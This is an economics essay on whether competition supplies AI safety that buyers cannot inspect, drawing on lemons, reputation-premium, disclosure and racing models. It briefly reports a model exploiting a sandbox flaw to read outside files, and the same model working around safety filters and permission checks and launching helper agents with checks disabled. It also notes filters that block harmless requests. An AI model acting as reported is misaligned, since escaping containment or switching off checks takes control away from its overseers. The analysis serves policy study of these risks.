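# Whether competitive markets supply AI safety that buyers cannot inspect

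## Which safety properties buyers can see, and who bears the harm

Competition gives companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) a reason to improve what customers notice and pay for. Users can tell within a minute that a chatbot is slow and switch to a faster one, but they will probably never know if its developer barely tested it before release. A well-tested chatbot and a barely tested one can answer the same everyday questions at the same speed and price. They may differ only in what they do once in fifty thousand conversations, or when someone wants help with a crime.

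A market may fail to supply AI safety for two reasons that are easy to confuse. Buyers may be unable to see a safety property, so they cannot reward the firm that provides it. Or they may see it but have little reason to pay for it, because someone else is harmed when it is missing. Better information helps with the first problem but may do nothing for the second.

### How a model is tested and released

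A developer trains a model on a large body of text and other data, then trains it further to behave as an assistant. Its staff run evaluations, which use questions or staged scenarios to probe what the model can do and how it misbehaves. The developer also chooses safeguards, meaning the training, filtering, monitoring or access limits that should prevent harmful use or behaviour. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (September 2026) describes the usual cycle as testing, fixes, more testing and then a decision on release. Developers sometimes decide against general release, as Anthropic did in April 2026 when it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited set of partners, for defensive security work, because of the model's capabilities.

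Developers usually release a new model with a system card, a report on the model's tests and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages. The company ran most of the evaluations itself and used independent evaluators, outside bodies that test a model or check a developer's safety work, for some of the rest. Even long system cards can still give little detail about how developers reached their results, NPR reported.

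Many buyers never deal with the developer. A law firm's research tool or a shop's customer-service bot often runs on another company's model. The European Union's AI Act calls a firm that builds a model into its own AI system a "downstream provider". The definition, as reproduced by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, covers both firms that use their own model and firms that get one by contract. A firm that gets its model by contract is itself a buyer. It did not watch the developer's tests, and its customers are one step further removed from them.

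### Search, experience and credence attributes

Economists have sorted product qualities by when buyers find out about them. *Advertising as Information* (Nelson 1974) restates a 1970 distinction between search qualities, which buyers can judge by inspection before buying, and experience qualities, which they discover only afterwards. The style of a dress is a search quality and the taste of canned tuna is an experience quality. The tuna buyer's main power is to refuse to buy the brand again. That works tolerably well because the buyer learns the taste quickly, from a single can.

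*Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence qualities, which stay expensive to judge even after purchase. Repair work is the standard example. As *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* (Chiu and Karni, 2020) retells the argument, the customer can see that the problem is gone but not whether all the work on the bill was necessary. This difficulty arises because the seller has expertise that the customer lacks and because it is cheaper for one firm to do both the diagnosis and the repair. AI has something like the second condition, since the company that looks for a model's faults is mostly the company that sells the model. The analogy is loose in one respect, because a motorist does not know what the car needs, whereas an AI buyer knows to want a thoroughly tested model but cannot confirm having received one, much as a shopper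 cannot confirm that eggs are free-range.

These labels apply to individual properties, and a single chatbot has properties of every kind. Its price is a search attribute. Its everyday accuracy is an experience attribute, at least where users can check the answers, such as when a programmer runs code and finds that it doesn't work. But Zhang, Li and Bao (2026), in *AI as a Credence Good*, point out that much of a model's reliability is hard to judge even after use. A fluent answer may contain invented citations, a program may fail only in unusual cases, and wrong medical advice may look persuasive to anyone who is not a doctor.

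Buyers can judge search attributes before purchase and experience attributes in ordinary use, so both are visible properties. Credence attributes are hidden properties, which buyers cannot judge at reasonable cost even after long use. Whether a property is hidden depends partly on the buyer, because a bank with its own testing team can judge properties that a freelancer cannot. The distinction matters because, in economic theory, a market where buyers cannot tell good products from bad ones may lose all its good sellers.

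### Harm to people outside the sale

Who gets hurt is a separate question from what the buyer knows. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives the example of Volkswagen's 2018 recall of more than 8,000 vehicles over a possible brake fault. Bad brakes endanger the people in the car, but also pedestrians and other drivers, who had no say in the purchase. Harm to people who are neither buyer nor seller is third-party harm, which economists call a negative externality. Companies tend to spend too little on preventing it because they don't bear its full cost.

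Crossing the two questions gives a table with four cells.

| | Harm falls mainly on the buyer | Harm falls mainly on others |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer can see the property | Everyday accuracy | Features that users want but that injure others |
| Buyer cannot see the property | Rare failures | Misuse resistance; containment of models during a developer's own tests |

Competition should work best for everyday accuracy. Askell and colleagues give the standard argument that if consumers know how safe a product is and prefer safer ones, they will refuse an unsafe product or pay less for it, and its maker's reputation will suffer. The same reasoning applies to any visible fault that loses the customer money or time.

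Askell and colleagues use facial recognition as an example of a feature that some customers want but that can harm other people. Microsoft has argued that people could use it to invade privacy or suppress political speech. A customer who buys it to identify protesters in a crowd can see how well it works. Giving that customer more information will not protect the protesters, and it may help the customer choose the most effective product. Without liability or regulation, Askell and colleagues say, safeguards may cost the developer more than it gains from them, even if it would prefer that its product did no harm.

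Rare failures pose the opposite problem. They are serious faults so infrequent that a single buyer is unlikely to encounter one, such as a coding agent (a model that carries out programming tasks by itself) deleting an important database. The database's owner would gladly pay to avoid this, but cannot tell from ordinary use which product is less likely to do it.

Misuse resistance is how hard it is to get an AI system to help with harmful acts. Honest customers never ask for help with a weapon, so they never learn whether the model would refuse, and the victims would be other people. They do notice when a safeguard blocks their own harmless requests. Anthropic acknowledges that the filters on Fable 5.1 will go on blocking some of these because the company chose a wide safety margin. It also reports that the underlying model gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more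 often than its recent predecessors, which few customers would have discovered on their own. If customers see only the inconvenience of a safeguard, competition may push developers to loosen it.

Containment is even harder for customers to see. Developers and their partners often test a model in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep its actions from affecting anything outside. During external testing of Mythos 5.1, a partner saw the model exploit a flaw in the sandbox to read files outside it; Anthropic rated the incident low in severity. Such tests can happen before any customer has the model, and a containment failure can harm a company that bought nothing, as in the breach at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

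The table uses the word "mainly" because its cells overlap. For example, a rare failure in a hospital's software injures patients, not the hospital that chose it, and a careless buyer may end up paying for harm to strangers.

### Testing effort is an input

Buyers cannot see how much time, staff and computing power a developer spent looking for dangerous or faulty behaviour, just as restaurant customers cannot see how many hours went into cleaning the kitchen. Buyers can at best infer the effort from the finished product, and the inference is poor. A product may have a clean record because of careful testing, luck, or users who ask nothing difficult. A system card may list many faults because its developer looked harder than any other.

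Outsiders sometimes learn directly how much safety testing a model received. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, disclosed that it got four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before release, though OpenAI had agreed to five. Under the voluntary standard that SecureBio follows, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. NPR could report this because SecureBio had published it, and nobody could have worked it out by using Astra.

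If buyers knew exactly how much testing each developer did, they would still have to know whether it was enough, which is difficult even for the developer. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) considers how likely the next session is to reveal a new kind of failure, much as ecologists use the animals seen so far to estimate how likely the next one is to belong to a new species. The paper sorts the failures in about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents into 538 kinds. On average, it took about 3,000 sessions to establish with 95% confidence that the chance of a new kind of failure in the next session was below 10%, which is a lenient target.

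Their mathematics also implies that the number of tests a developer ran is not enough to judge it by. Any useful bound on the unseen failures has to depend on what the tests found, because for any number of tests, a system could have so many different faults, each so rare, that the tests would miss nearly all of them. A developer's report that it ran a million tests therefore guarantees nothing unless it also says what the developer found and how.

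Every extra week of testing costs money and delays the release. Askell and colleagues doubt that a company will always recover this cost through higher sales or fewer lawsuits, particularly if being first to market is valuable.

### How many clean uses it takes

Instead of assessing effort, buyers could judge the product by its record. A short calculation shows how much they can learn from the record about rare failures. If each use has an independent chance *p* of ending in a serious failure, the chance of *n* uses in a row without one is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, that value is about 3/*n*. Medical statisticians call this 95% upper bound the rule of three.

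A thousand uses without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 3 in 1,000. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 such uses. A customer who uses the product 50 times a day would need more than 16 years to reach that number.

Comparing rival products is even harder for buyers. Suppose a customer uses a product 10,000 times a year. If it fails once in 100,000 uses, the customer has about a 90% chance of a year without failures. If it fails ten times as often, the chance is still about 37%. More than a third of the much worse product's customers would therefore see no failures that year, and could sincerely recommend it.

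Developers' tests have the same problem on a larger scale. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) contrasts evaluation sets of hundreds to thousands of queries with the billions of queries that language models handle each day. At a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, each billion queries would produce 10,000 failures. Models that look equally good on ordinary tests can also have different rates of rare failure. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) compared models on a type of school mathematics problem that all of them get right well over 99% of the time. On one template, an open OpenAI model failed in 0.025% of cases and a model from Alibaba's Qwen family in 0.061%, about two and a half times as often. Some other models had no failures on some templates at an evaluation size of a million, but the upper bound on their failure rate was still about 5 in a million (the paper uses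 a stricter confidence level than 95%).

Some methods do better than counting. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* concentrates its tests where failures cluster. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* extrapolates from the worst queries in a small test to the even worse ones a larger sample would contain, though its forecasts can be sensitive to which queries are tested. Both methods help a specialist with spare computing power more than they help a typical customer, who does not know which failures to look for.

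For agents that attempt long tasks, how much a clean test record shows also depends on what happens after a mistake. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a dangerous four-step task and an agent that failed all ten of its test attempts at each step. It estimates how many attempts the agent could make in actual use before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%. The answer is at least 169 if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but 10 if it keeps its progress. Both figures also assume that the agent is no more likely to succeed at a step in actual use than in the test, which the test cannot confirm.

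### What pooled reports add

No single customer has 300,000 uses, but 300 customers with 1,000 each together have that many, so pooling their reports can show buyers as a group a property that is hidden from each of them. The developer is well placed to pool this evidence because it can monitor use across many people. For instance, Anthropic found from monitoring internal use that Mythos 5.1 sometimes worked around safety filters or faulty permission checks, and very rarely launched helper agents with the checks switched off. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored completions. A customer would need 30,000 clean uses to rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000, and few could have done that alone, so the seller holds the best evidence.

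Another weakness of customer reports, well known to drug safety specialists, is that a lack of them does not show that no failures occurred. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends that when a study records no harms, reviewers ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that regulators' guidance advises drug companies not to estimate how common a side effect is from the rate of spontaneous reports.

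If customers recognise and report only a fraction *d* of failures, then *n* uses without a report give an upper bound on the failure rate of about 3/(*nd*), not 3/*n*. With one failure in ten reported, 300,000 uses without a report support a bound of about 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100,000. In practice nobody knows *d*, so nobody knows which bound the record supports.

Delay and poor traceability both make *d* smaller. A security hole in AI-written code may go unnoticed for a year before anyone exploits it, and until then every use of that code counts as safe. By the time the reports arrive, the developer may have replaced the model, and the old model's record is only limited evidence about the new one. Misuse is even harder to count. Someone who loses their savings to a fraudulent message usually cannot tell which model wrote it, or whether a model wrote it at all, and the fraudster, who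 does know, has no reason to report it.

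## Economic theory of quality that buyers cannot check

If customers learn so little about hidden properties from experience, a seller who neglects those properties can often charge as much as one who doesn't. In *The Market for "Lemons"*, Akerlof (1970) used second-hand cars to show what this can do to a market ("lemon" is American slang for a bad car). The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001), which awards the Nobel prize in economics, called the article probably the most important contribution to the economics of information.

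### How careful sellers disappear

A made-up example with two kinds of seller shows the mechanism. Careful sellers have costs of 85 per unit and a product worth 100 to buyers. Careless sellers have costs of 40 and a product worth 60. Buyers know that half the sellers are careful but cannot tell which ones, so they offer at most 80, the average value of a unit. Careful sellers would lose 5 on every unit at that price, so they leave. Buyers realise that only careless sellers remain and cut their offers to 60. Buyers and careful sellers lose the gain of 15 (100 minus 85) they would have shared on each unit, even though buyers would have paid a careful seller's price if they could have recognised one.

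If a share *h* of sellers are careful, buyers offer 60 + 40*h*, which covers a careful seller's costs only when *h* is at least 62.5%. At exactly that share, everyone trades at 85, but careful sellers break even while careless ones make 45. Any seller who can choose how careful to be therefore has a reason to become careless.

Akerlof's own example is more extreme. The quality of cars ranges evenly from 0 to 2. Owners value a car at its quality, and buyers value it at one and a half times its quality. At a price *p* (up to 2), only owners of cars with quality below *p* want to sell, so the average car on offer has quality *p*/2 and is worth 3*p*/4 to a buyer. That is less than *p*, so nobody buys. A lower price doesn't help, because the owners of the best remaining cars then withdraw them too. No car changes hands at any price, although every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.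 Akerlof thought the larger loss from dishonesty may be the honest business that never takes place, rather than the money that cheated buyers lose.

The result depends on strong assumptions. Sellers know the quality of their own product but cannot prove it, while buyers know only the average. Quality is also fixed before anyone trades, and sellers have no reputation to protect. Akerlof shows that if sellers knew no more than buyers, trade would go on normally at a price that reflected expected quality.

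AI developers fit these assumptions only partly. No developer knows all the ways its model can fail, and it cannot hide failures it doesn't know about. But it does know how much it spent looking for them, and buyers don't. It also chooses how much to spend, whereas the owner of an old car doesn't choose the car's quality. A developer whose customers will not pay for testing is therefore more likely to test less than to leave the market, so buyers still have much the same selection of products.

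The assumption that fits the AI market worst is that sellers are anonymous. Leading AI developers are few and well known, and they sell to the same customers month after month. Akerlof recognized that brand names let buyers retaliate against a disappointing seller by no longer buying from it.

### When a reputation is worth keeping

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when the fear of losing customers is enough to keep a seller honest. They assumed that courts do not enforce contracts and that sellers place no value on honesty for its own sake. They also assumed, unrealistically, that if a firm cheats one customer, all customers know by the next period. Those customers then never buy from the firm again.

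The threat of losing customers does not deter a firm from cheating if its price only covers cost, because it makes no profit on future sales. The price has to include a reputation premium, a profit on each sale large enough that the seller does better by keeping quality high than by cheating and losing customers when caught.

The size of the premium follows from a short calculation. Let *m* be the profit per sale, *s* the saving per sale from cutting quality and *r* the interest rate per period. From here on, *d* is the chance that customers catch a cheating seller within the period (not the share of failures they report, as it was above). A seller who makes one sale per period and cheats once gains *s* immediately. With probability *d* it then loses *m* in every later period. An income of *m* per period for ever, starting next period, is worth *m*/*r* today, so the expected loss is *dm*/*r*.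 Honesty pays if this is at least *s*, which means

*m* ≥ *rs*/*d*.

A seller who plans to go on cheating until somebody notices faces exactly the same condition.

In the textbook case customers always notice, so *d* is 1 and the premium is *rs*. *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (Shapiro 1983) showed that high-quality goods must sell above their cost in such a market, and that the premium also repays sellers for building a reputation. An earlier draft, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (Shapiro 1980), allows for imperfect detection by dividing *r* by the probability that customers observe the true quality. It gives safety features as an example of an attribute that is difficult to detect even after purchase.

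Suppose *r* is 0.1 and *s* is 10. If customers always catch a cheat, the premium is 1, and a careful product has to sell for 11 more than a careless one (10 for the extra cost and 1 for the premium). If they catch a cheat only 1% of the time, the premium is 100 and the careful product has to sell for 110 more. A buyer who values careful production at an extra 30 would pay 11 but not 110, and would stop being willing to pay once *d* fell below 5%. Klein and Leffler accept that the necessary premium may exceed what better quality is worth to buyers, in which case firms supply only the minimum quality.

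Klein and Leffler argue that entry by new firms does not eliminate the premium, because firms compete for it by spending money they could not recover if their customers left, for example on logos, expensive signs and advertising. This spending acts as collateral. On their account, a celebrity endorsement can reassure buyers even if the celebrity does not use the product, because it shows that the firm has paid a lot for a name it would not want to ruin. Production costs can serve the same purpose if the firm could not recover them by closing down. An AI developer that reports losses can therefore still have a lot at stake, because it cannot recover the money it spent on training a model if its customers leave.

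Klein and Leffler cite aspirin sales as evidence that buyers pay for assurance when the stakes are high. Unbranded products had 7% of the American market for ordinary aspirin but only 1% for children's aspirin. Anxious parents might choose branded tablets whether or not they were safer, so the figures are better evidence of demand for assurance than of its supply.

### Rare failures and the chance of being caught

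For rare failures, *d* depends heavily on whether customers share what they see. Suppose that skimping on tests causes one serious failure in every 100,000 uses, and that each customer uses the product 1,000 times a year. A customer who relies on personal experience has about a 1% chance of seeing such a failure in a year. With the numbers above, the premium is 100 per customer per year. If 300 customers pool their experience, the chance that at least one sees a failure is about 95%, and the premium falls to just over 1. If they report only one failure in ten, the chance that the group hears of one drops to about 26%, and the premium rises to about 4.

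This somewhat overstates how well reputation works, because a careful seller's product also fails occasionally. Customers have to conclude that the seller was careless, and one failure is rarely enough evidence. They also have to know whose product failed. Klein and Leffler note that when customers cannot identify the firm responsible, the damage falls on the whole industry, and no single firm has much reason to prevent it. A fraudulent message that could have come from any of a dozen models harms the reputation of AI in general more than that of the developer whose model wrote it.

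Reputation normally works better when customers buy often. A restaurant that serves a bad meal may lose the customer by next week, so it gains little from bad food before then. This advantage mostly disappears when failures are rare. Going from yearly to monthly subscriptions divides the interest rate per period, *r*, by about twelve, but it also divides the chance of meeting a failure within the period, *d*, by about twelve, so the ratio *r*/*d* hardly changes.

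Faults that buyers are certain to discover, but only after a long time, cause a related problem. In Shapiro's draft, a delay of *n* periods before buyers observe quality raises the premium from *rs* to ((1 + *r*)^*n* − 1)*s*. With the same numbers, a five-year delay raises it from 1 to about 6. The effect is much milder than that of a 1% chance of detection, which suggests that sellers are less tempted to leave a security hole that everyone will find in five years than one that probably nobody will ever trace. In *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation*, Shapiro (1982) concludes more generally that reputation can work only imperfectly, because it rewards good quality with a lag.

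Much of the cost of testing a model does not depend on how many people use it, so the cost per customer falls as a developer gains customers. A testing programme that costs 10 million comes to 10 per customer for a developer with a million customers, but only 0.10 for one with 100 million. The saving per customer from skipping the tests, and so the premium needed to prevent that, shrinks in proportion. Other safety costs do grow with the number of users. A filter that checks every answer uses computing power each time, and a month's delay loses a large developer more sales than a small one.

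The premium also shrinks if the law limits how far a seller can cut quality. Suppose a minimum standard makes every seller spend 4 of the 10 that a careless one would have saved. Carelessness now saves only 6, and with a 1% chance of detection the premium falls from 100 to 60. Shapiro weighs this benefit against the loss to buyers who would have preferred the cheapest product. When buyers cannot observe a property, the standard helps only if an inspector can.

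### Price wars and short races

In Klein and Leffler's model, buyers know that a seller whose price is too low to include the premium has no reason to stay honest. They won't buy from that seller, so undercutting a careful rival attracts no customers.

To behave like this, buyers need to know what careful production costs. Klein and Leffler concede that buyers usually don't, and that a high price may come from an inefficient firm as easily as from an honest one. Similarly, a cheap AI model may come from a developer with better engineering or from one that skipped half the tests. If buyers assume better engineering, rivals have to match the price and lose the profit that gave them a reason to stay honest. Price competition, which usually benefits buyers, can therefore remove the incentive to supply safety they cannot see.

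Klein and Leffler add that reputation is unlikely to work where a cheating firm can greatly expand output at little extra cost, because it can then cheat a huge number of people before they find out. Their extreme example is money, which costs almost nothing to print and which governments therefore usually supply. AI is a less extreme case because, although copying a model is almost free, running it for millions of new customers takes a lot of computing power, which limits how fast a careless developer can grow.

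The calculation of *m*/*r* also assumed that profits continue for ever. If everyone knows when a firm will make its last sale, no premium is high enough to prevent cheating. The firm will cheat in the last period because it has no later sales to lose. Buyers expect this and pay only for minimum quality in that period, so the firm has no future premium to lose by cheating in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. If the final date is uncertain, reputation can still sustain quality, but at a higher price.

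Suppose the firm's future profits have a chance *h* of ending each year, because a rival overtakes it or because it wins so decisively that its customers have nowhere else to go. Later profits are then worth *m*(1 − *h*)/(*r* + *h*) instead of *m*/*r*, and the condition becomes *m* ≥ *s*(*r* + *h*)/(*d*(1 − *h*)). The table keeps *r* at 0.1 and *s* at 10.

| Chance per year that customers catch a cheat | Premium if profits can last indefinitely | Premium if there is an even chance each year that they end |
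|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 12 |
| 10% | 10 | 120 |
| 1% | 100 | 1,200 |

A developer that expects a short race therefore has a much weaker reason to protect its name, even if customers are vigilant. (Models of AI races add rivals who react to one another's choices.)

Two of Klein and Leffler's observations are more encouraging. A firm that expects demand to grow, as many AI developers do, needs a smaller premium because it has more future sales to lose. A firm that sells many products also has more at stake if customers who feel cheated by one abandon the rest. For example, unhappy chatbot customers could also stop buying the company's cloud storage and office software.

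### Why good sellers should reveal their quality

Reputation relies on what customers find out for themselves, but a careful seller could instead show them evidence of its quality. In the example with two kinds of seller, a careful seller that could prove its quality for less than 15 would do so, sell at 100 and make a profit, and the lost trade would resume.

Grossman (1981) argued in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* that sellers will reveal even mediocre quality. For example, the seller of a closed box that can hold up to 100 apples might be allowed to keep quiet about the number inside but not to lie about it. A seller with three apples could get a better price by saying "at least three" than by saying nothing, so buyers take silence to mean that the box is empty. Buyers likewise take "at least six" to mean exactly six, because a seller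 with seven would have said "at least seven", so the seller can do no better than state the true number.

With many sellers, the best reveal their quality first so that buyers will not lump them in with the rest. The best of those who remain then do the same, and this process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the worst are silent. Grossman's version is stronger because it needs no competition and applies even to a monopolist who will never see the buyer again. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion for a salesman who holds several pieces of data and may conceal any of them but may not misreport them. The buyer assumes the worst about whatever is missing, so the salesman conceals nothing.

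If this held for AI, a buyer could treat every test missing from a system card as a bad result. But a central question in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, Dranove and Jin's (2010) survey of the research on disclosure, is why sellers do not reveal their quality voluntarily.

For disclosure to inform buyers, truthful claims must be easy to make and to check. Anyone can weigh a diamond, but, to use Grossman's example, a patient cannot verify a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer specialist in the world. An explanation detailed enough to verify might take years of medical school to understand. An AI developer's claim to have tested a model thoroughly is closer to the doctor's claim, because buyers cannot easily check it.

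Grossman acknowledges that the result fails when disclosure is costly. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and proof costs 10. If everyone below 20 stays silent, buyers pay 10 for an unproven product, the average quality in that group. A seller with quality 15 would get only 15 − 10 = 5 by proving it, so silence is better. Only sellers above 20 gain by disclosing. Buyers can still infer that a silent seller's quality is below 20, but they no longer learn its exact level.

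A more serious problem for testing effort is that buyers must know what information the seller has. Milgrom acknowledges that his buyers can, in effect, verify a statement such as "I have reported everything I know". Suppose they cannot, and that only half of all developers have tested their products. Each product is equally likely to be worth 100 or 60, and testing reveals the value without changing it. Out of every four developers, on average, one has a good result and publishes it, one has a bad result and two have no result. If the last three say nothing, buyers cannot tell them apart and pay the average of their expected values (60, 80 and 80), which is about 73. The developer with the bad result therefore gets 73 instead of the 60 it would get by publishing.

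Even a developer that publishes a great deal may not inform its customers much. In another version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only *k* of the salesman's pieces of data, and the salesman shows the *k* best. The buyer infers that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. A customer who reads the five most flattering results out of fifty therefore learns an upper limit on the other forty-five, but not how far below it they fall. A 200-page system card lets the developer report more, but the customer can still absorb only so much of it.

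Zhang and colleagues apply a similar idea to AI, in a model with two developers. A developer with a high-quality model can buy credible certification, but only some users can interpret it. Under some conditions both developers sell low-quality models, although society would be better off if one of them sold a high-quality model. This happens even though the better technology exists and nobody lies, because too few users can tell what the certificate means and pay accordingly.

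Buyers may also not know what to ask. Grossman's argument works for a few specific facts, such as the number of apples, because a buyer can demand that the seller disclose each one. A house has so many possible defects that a buyer may not know which to ask about. Buyers of an AI agent with hundreds of known kinds of failure, and an unknown number of others, face the same problem on a larger scale.

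Finally, unravelling requires buyers to agree on what counts as good news. Hotz and Xiao (2006), in *Strategic Information Disclosure*, show that when products have several attributes and buyers have different preferences, a firm of either high or low quality may reveal nothing even if disclosure is free. Misuse resistance is plausibly such a case, since a school may want a chatbot that refuses anything doubtful, while a security researcher wants one that refuses as little as possible. A published refusal rate will put off one of them.

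### Guarantees instead of statements

A seller that cannot prove quality directly can promise to pay when its product fails. This is useful for rare failures, because the customer does not need to know how often they happen. Suppose a serious failure costs a customer 20,000. A developer whose product fails this way for one customer in 1,000 each year would spend about 20 per customer per year to cover the full loss. A rival whose product fails ten times as often would spend about 200. No single customer could see the difference from experience, but each could compare the prices of two products with the same guarantee.

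Grossman shows that, under certain assumptions, a seller who offers less than a full warranty reveals that its quality is poor, because only a poor-quality seller would gain by doing so. Both sides must be able to see whether a failure occurred, and the customer must do nothing to make one more likely. Both sides can see that a database has been deleted, but they may not be able to see that a medical answer is subtly wrong. The second assumption is a problem for coding agents, because the customer decides what the agent may access. When thousands of customers use the same model, one fault can also affect them all at once and leave the developer unable to pay their claims.

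Grossman was surprised that sellers did not offer guarantees more often, and remarked that people can buy theft insurance, but not from the company that sells the burglar alarm. Shapiro thought guarantees were useful but necessarily incomplete. For example, a washing machine may come with a one-year guarantee even if its owner expects it to last ten years.

### When the harm falls on strangers

So far, poor quality has harmed the buyer. Suppose now that it harms strangers instead, and that everyone is fully informed. A safeguard costs 2 per sale and prevents harm worth 20. The product costs 50 without the safeguard and 52 with it, and works equally well for the buyer either way, so buyers choose the cheaper version. A firm that includes the safeguard either loses customers or pays the 2 itself, so in a competitive market no firm includes it, and society is worse off by 18 on every sale.

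Disclosure does not help here, because these buyers already know which products have the safeguard. Reputation does not help either, because customers have no reason to punish a firm that has served them well. The strangers would gain by jointly paying for the safeguard, but they are scattered and most don't know they will be harmed.

The outcome changes if buyers care enough about strangers. A buyer who minds a stranger's loss a tenth as much as their own would value the safeguard at 2 and be just willing to pay for it. The outcome also changes if the law makes the seller pay for the harm. A seller who expects to pay for more than a tenth of it saves money by including the safeguard, so the law need not make the seller liable for the whole 20.

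Sellers may also care about the harm their products do. Askell and colleagues describe the purely profit-seeking company as an abstraction and a kind of worst case, and note that employees of technology companies have shown concern about their products' effects on society. Like reputation, such concern needs some profit to be effective, and how far a company can act on it depends on how much profit it earns. A developer that makes a profit of 10 on each sale can give up 2 to protect strangers, but one whose rivals have forced its price down to cost cannot do so for long.

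Buyers' good intentions help much less if the safeguard is also hidden. With an interest rate of 0.1 and a 1% chance of catching a seller who leaves the safeguard out, the reputation premium is 20. A trustworthy product then has to sell for 22 more than an untrustworthy one. Since it prevents only 20 in harm, even a buyer who cared about strangers as much as about themselves would refuse to pay the difference.

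### Hidden quality as a by-product

The best hope for unregulated competition is that it supplies some hidden quality as a by-product of quality that customers notice. A restaurant that refrigerates its fish properly because customers want it to taste fresh will also give fewer of them food poisoning. Similarly, a developer that makes an AI agent better at understanding instructions, because customers notice misunderstandings, should also make it less likely to cause rare disasters such as deleting a database by mistake.

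In general form, let *V* be the visible quality of a product and *H* its hidden quality, with

*H* = *kV* + *E*.

Here *k* is the amount of hidden quality that comes with each unit of visible quality, and *E* is the hidden quality produced by effort that does not improve visible quality. Buyers pay for *V*, so competition raises it until further improvement would cost more than they will pay. Nobody pays for *E*, so it stays at zero. If *k* is positive, buyers still get *kV* of hidden quality.

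The reputation condition is unnecessary here, because a seller who cannot save money by being careless needs no premium to be careful. Shapiro mentions a similar case in his draft, in which expensive machinery makes good service cheaper for a car repair shop to provide, so customers might take the machinery as a sign of good work. He set such cases aside to study reputation alone. Safety supplied as a by-product can also protect people who aren't the buyers. Drivers want good brakes for their own sake, and pedestrians benefit without paying.

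Competition can supply too little hidden quality even when that quality rises with the accuracy buyers see. Buyers stop paying for better accuracy when they stop noticing it, perhaps at one error a month, and the hidden quality that comes with that level of accuracy may be far below what a hospital or a bank needs. Sellers then have no competitive reason to improve further, however much the extra safety would be worth.

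The link between visible and hidden quality can also break when sellers find a cheaper way to improve only what customers notice. A restaurant can make old fish taste better with a strong sauce. A developer can train a model to sound careful and well informed without making it right more often. The risk grows if buyers start treating the visible property as evidence of the hidden one, because imitating it then becomes more profitable.

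In some cases *k* is negative, and competition makes things worse. Askell and colleagues give the example of limiting the speed of self-driving cars, which makes them safer but less attractive to passengers in a hurry. In the model by Zhang and colleagues, the AI with fewer errors is slower and more expensive, so it does worse on two things that every customer can judge. Misuse resistance may be the hardest case. A model that is better at doing what its user asks is more useful to honest customers and fraudsters alike, so a developer that competes on helpfulness alone will also help fraudsters.

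## Theoretical models of competition and safety among AI developers

AI developers respond to their rivals as well as their customers, so how long a developer tests a model depends partly on how soon it expects a rival to release a similar one. Economists and computer scientists have modelled this competition and disagree about whether it makes AI safer.

### Why developers may race

Askell and colleagues name three things that normally push companies to make safe products: the market, liability law and regulation. They expect all three to be weaker for AI. Customers may be unable to assess a complex model, and waiting to see how often it fails is a poor strategy if a failure is irreversible. Courts may struggle to hold any one company responsible for diffuse harm, such as a general loss of trust in what people read online. Damages may also exceed what a company can pay, in which case it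 has no financial reason to care whether a disaster costs ten times its assets or a thousand times. Regulators need detailed knowledge of the technology to avoid rules that are too strict or too lax, and AI companies can move abroad fairly easily.

Competition weakens these incentives further if being first is valuable. Suppose two developers compete for a market worth 100. If both test thoroughly, they release at the same time and earn 50 each. If only one rushes, it wins 80 of the market but expects accidents to cost it 20, so it earns 60 and the careful developer earns 20. If both rush, each earns 50 − 20 = 30. Each developer earns 10 more by rushing, whatever its rival does, so both rush and earn 30 when they could have earned 50, which economists call a collective action problem.

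A price war between companies has the same structure, but customers gain from the lower prices. When companies compete by cutting safety tests, they expose customers and third parties to more risk.

Askell and colleagues ask why drug companies, which also gain from launching early, do not race to the bottom in this way. They think the most plausible answer is that regulation, liability and market pressure make drug companies bear more of the cost of unsafe products. In the example, raising the cost of accidents to a rushing developer from 20 to 31 likewise makes testing the better choice whatever the rival does.

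Companies might also cooperate on testing while competing on everything else. Askell and colleagues expect this to be easier when companies trust each other, lose little by being careful alone, and gain little by cheating when rivals are careful. In the example, a developer loses 30 by being careful alone and gains 10 by cheating.

These arguments assume at least a moderate advantage to being first, which Askell and colleagues acknowledge may not exist. Late entrants can build on the leader's research, and they know more about the market and the rules. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), however, warns that a developer that delays a release for extra tests may lose market share to less cautious competitors.

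### When accidents cost the seller money

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, reaches a more favourable result for competition. One company provides a model to *m* competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to run customer-service chatbots. A chatbot might give a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, which would damage the agency's reputation. Both the provider and the agencies can make such accidents rarer by training the model on more data. They act in this order:

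1. The provider chooses its amount of safety training, *n*.
2. Each firm bargains separately with the provider over an access fee.
3. Each firm chooses how much safety training of its own to add, *k*.
4. The firms decide how much to sell, and prices adjust until customers buy all of it.

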